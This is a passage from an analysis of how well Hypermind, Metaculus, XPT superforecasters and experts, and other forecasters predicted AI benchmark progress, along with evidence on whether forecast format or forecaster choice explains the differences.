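Hypermind's miss on MATH in 2022 was mostly due to a result that also surprised better-informed people. That excuse is much weaker for its miss on MMLU in 2023, because by then everyone had seen the first results, and Steinhardt had published his argument for a higher number weeks before forecasting closed. Other forecasters, including the Metaculus crowd, expected a much higher score than Hypermind's crowd did. The MMLU miss was most likely due to a lack of expertise or effort, though old forecasts and the limits on forecast width may have made it worse.

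### Hypermind's other AI forecasts

Nobody seems to have published scores for the AI questions on the play-money market. An outsider could calculate them from Hypermind's published data, but the sample would be small, since only about 46 markets cover science, technology and health.

Hypermind also collected a larger set of AI forecasts outside its market. Open Philanthropy recommended a $121,124 contract for Hypermind to work with Metaculus on an AI forecasting tournament, according to Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*. The two platforms ran the same questions in parallel. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy analysed only the Metaculus forecasts, on the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Hypermind's forecasts on those questions apparently have not been scored.

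Scoring them would be worthwhile because the Metaculus results depended heavily on the type of question. Prieto found that forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, with no sign of bias in either direction across all the questions. If Hypermind's crowd made similar errors, the benchmark contest makes its AI forecasting look worse than it was, since the only questions with published results are about test scores.

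## Did Metaculus and superforecaster panels do better on AI?

Metaculus beat Hypermind in what seems to be the only published direct comparison on AI, but that comparison covers just two questions. The case that superforecasters beat Hypermind is weaker, because nobody seems to have compared the two groups on the same AI questions.

In his 2023 review, Steinhardt ranked five sets of forecasts, from best to worst:

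1. the Metaculus crowd
2. Steinhardt himself, almost level with Metaculus
3. AI experts in the XPT
4. superforecasters in the XPT
5. Hypermind's crowd in the benchmark contest

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* They forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other sources, and tried to change each other's minds.

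Steinhardt judged the forecasts by looking at where the results fell on each group's curve, without calculating scores. He was judging his own forecasts along with everyone else's, but he had published them a year earlier, so readers could check them.

### Metaculus and Hypermind on the same two questions

Forecasters on Metaculus and Hypermind both predicted the best MATH and MMLU scores as of 30 June 2023. Steinhardt used the Metaculus forecasts from 17 July 2022 and Hypermind's from 14 August, when its round closed. Hypermind's forecasters therefore had four more weeks of news and could read Steinhardt's forecasts.

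The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's curve, and the MMLU result of 86.4% at the 66th. The Metaculus curves were very similar but slightly higher, so both results were well within the range Metaculus forecasters expected. Hypermind arguably did better on MATH, where its narrower curve still included the result, but the MMLU result was far outside Hypermind's range.

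The log score depends on the height of a forecaster's probability curve at the actual result, so one bad miss can outweigh a small win. Suppose that all the curves were bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 10 points for Steinhardt and 5 for Hypermind. Hypermind's curve would be about 12% higher than Steinhardt's at the MATH result, but Steinhardt's would be about 22 times as high as Hypermind's at the MMLU result. The widths are only illustrative, but the example shows why Steinhardt was right to put Hypermind behind Metaculus on these two questions.

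The two questions were also not fully independent, because both outcomes depended largely on how good GPT-4, then unreleased, would be. GPT-4 set the MMLU record, and a version of it that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics set the MATH record.

Steinhardt's written reasoning is some evidence that his own success wasn't pure luck. He had expected MMLU scores to rise mainly because of general improvements such as larger models, and they did. On MATH he had listed most of the sources of improvement that later mattered. He admits he forgot that new models would train on more data and could have less specialised mathematical training than the old record holder.

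### Did the XPT superforecasters do better than Hypermind?

The XPT asked about MATH and MMLU scores in 2024 and 2030, but not 2023, so Steinhardt had no results to judge its forecasts by. Instead, he compared them with the Metaculus crowd's August 2023 forecasts for 2024. He took each group's 95th percentile, the score it thought had only a 5% chance of being exceeded, and checked how likely the Metaculus crowd thought a higher score was.

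| Forecasts made in 2022 | Chance of a higher MATH score | Chance of a higher MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | not given |

All of these are above 5%, and the superforecasters' are the highest. But forecasts do better on this test if they agree with Metaculus, which was one of the competitors. We also can't use the test to compare the XPT groups with Hypermind, because Steinhardt didn't apply it to Hypermind's forecasts for 2024.

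The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 how much probability each group had given to the actual outcomes. These included results on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
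| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave every outcome two to four times the probability the superforecasters did. This supports Steinhardt's decision to rank the experts higher, but it doesn't show that the superforecasters belong above Hypermind, because the figures don't cover Hypermind.

The closest thing to a fair comparison uses forecasts made without taking Minerva into account. In 2021, Hypermind's crowd expected a MATH score of 31% in June 2024. In the first stage of the XPT, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%. Minerva had just reached 50.3%, but the superforecasters had not predicted this and may not have had time to react. The actual score in mid-2024 was probably just over 90%, so both groups' forecasts were far too low.

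The superforecasters seem to have done better once they had taken Minerva into account. If their 7.2% for MMLU is the chance they gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, the result was just inside their 90% interval. Hypermind's range for 2023 missed by a wide margin. However, the superforecasters were forecasting about two years ahead instead of one, and people usually give wider ranges for more distant dates.

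XPT forecasters could also learn from Hypermind's mistakes, because they typically submitted their final forecasts in October 2022, after Steinhardt had published the first results of the benchmark contest. One participant cited the gap between Hypermind's 12.7% forecast for MATH and the 50.3% result as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

Steinhardt may well be right to rank Hypermind last, but the evidence for ranking it below the superforecasters is weak. Both groups underestimated progress on AI tests, and we can't say how large the difference between them was.

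The experts' advantage also seems to be specific to AI. Across the 38 resolved XPT questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The superforecasters predicted that 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured directly from the air and the experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In these cases the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

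Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: assume nothing will change, or extend the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

### How good is Metaculus on AI more generally?

The Metaculus crowd's success on MATH and MMLU is not typical of its AI forecasts. Prieto found that the crowd only narrowly beat chance in the Open Philanthropy tournament, with an average log score of 0.701 on the 69 resolved questions. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the range scores zero. The average for all resolved questions of this type on Metaculus was 2.17.

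About 30% of the tournament forecasts were no better than spreading probability evenly. Prieto looked at the biggest misses and didn't think they were explained by late surprises, such as an unexpected paper appearing the day before the deadline. Forecasts made about two years ahead were not measurably worse than those made less than a year ahead, and forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters.

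The prizes were much larger than Hypermind's. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* lists $50,000 in prizes, including $6,500 for essays. The low scores are another reason to doubt that more prize money alone would have fixed Hypermind's forecasts, although Prieto notes that the questions may have been harder than usual.

A hand-picked group of top forecasters and AI safety experts took part in an earlier Metaculus series on AI, from late 2019 and early 2020. They averaged 1.766 on questions with numerical answers, much better than the 0.701 in the later tournament. The difference may reflect who was forecasting, but only 11 of the earlier series' numerical questions had resolved, and they were different from those in the tournament.

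### The missing Hypermind forecasts

A larger comparison of Hypermind and Metaculus should be possible, because Hypermind ran questions from the same tournament. According to ActuIA, Hypermind's part ran from 16 February to 9 April 2021 and had 26 questions, so probably only some of the 111 on Metaculus were on both platforms. Even 20 shared questions would be many more than the two Steinhardt had.

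In his ActuIA interview, Servan-Schreiber said Hypermind would publish the crowd's forecasts in mid-April 2021. They don't seem to be available now, and Hypermind's list of research includes nothing about them.

The $121,124 contract that Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2021 probably paid for these 26 questions, since it covered the same four themes: hardware, test performance, research trends and economic impact.

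The first contract may not have paid for Steinhardt's contest. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* describes a second contract from the same month, for $147,180, "to support forecasts on AI development". This one is more likely to have funded the contest, but the description doesn't mention Steinhardt. He guesses that Open Philanthropy paid Hypermind directly, and thinks the funding mainly led him to use Hypermind instead of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and works with its superforecasters.

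### Do forecasters still underestimate AI progress?

More recent forecasts suggest that people don't always underestimate AI test scores. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Participants could also give an 80% interval.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals that contained the result |
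|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |

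The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too high on one and too low on two. On average, about 81% of the intervals for the five tests contained the result, close to the intended 80%. The figure for OSWorld may be slightly off, because Epoch AI raised the result from 66.3% after writing its review. For revenue, the median forecast was barely half the actual figure, and too many of the intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place.

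Most of these forecasters had heard about the survey through AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Nearly three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. People like this are less likely to underestimate AI than a crowd that mostly follows politics.

The survey's respondents were also forecasting about a year ahead, as Hypermind's crowd was for June 2022 and June 2023, so the short horizon can't fully explain why they did better. But they too relied heavily on recent news. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. If the survey had closed a few weeks earlier, its FrontierMath forecast would have looked much worse, as Hypermind's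 MATH forecast did when Minerva appeared.

### Was the problem the format or the forecasters?

Hypermind did well on politics with a market and badly on AI with a contest of probability curves, so the format could explain the difference. The best evidence on how much format matters comes from an experiment that Servan-Schreiber helped run in the Good Judgment Project, described in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2016).

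The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market or a prediction poll, and some of those in the poll worked in teams. Participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two ten-month seasons. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* adds that teams had up to 15 members and that the researchers kept superforecasters out of the experiment. Because the assignment was random, differences in accuracy should reflect the format and not the people.

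The market beat a simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers used an algorithm similar to the one in Prescience to combine the forecasts. Their advantage was greatest early in long-running questions. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10–20%. He cautions that a market with real money and thousands of traders might have done better.

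Asking people for probabilities instead of having them trade doesn't make forecasts worse if a good algorithm combines the answers. The benchmark contest probably used a plain average, the method that was less accurate than the market.

Even so, the effect is too small to explain Hypermind's miss on MMLU in 2023, when its median forecast was 13.9 points below the result. If a better format had cut the squared error by 20%, the median would still have been 12.4 points too low. This calculation is rough because the experiment covered events with a few possible outcomes, not test scores. But the format would need to matter far more on AI than it did on geopolitics to close the gap.

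The choice of forecasters probably mattered more. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions, but the experts gave the MMLU result more than three times as much probability. The superforecasters had earned their title mainly on geopolitical questions, where Penn Today reports that their combined forecasts beat those of the US intelligence community by about 30%. The superforecasters still underestimated AI, and Hypermind also selects its forecasters largely through questions about politics and economics.

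Metaculus did well on MATH and MMLU even though anyone can forecast there. This may be because its crowd included more people who followed AI closely than Hypermind's did, but nobody has compared who was in the two crowds.
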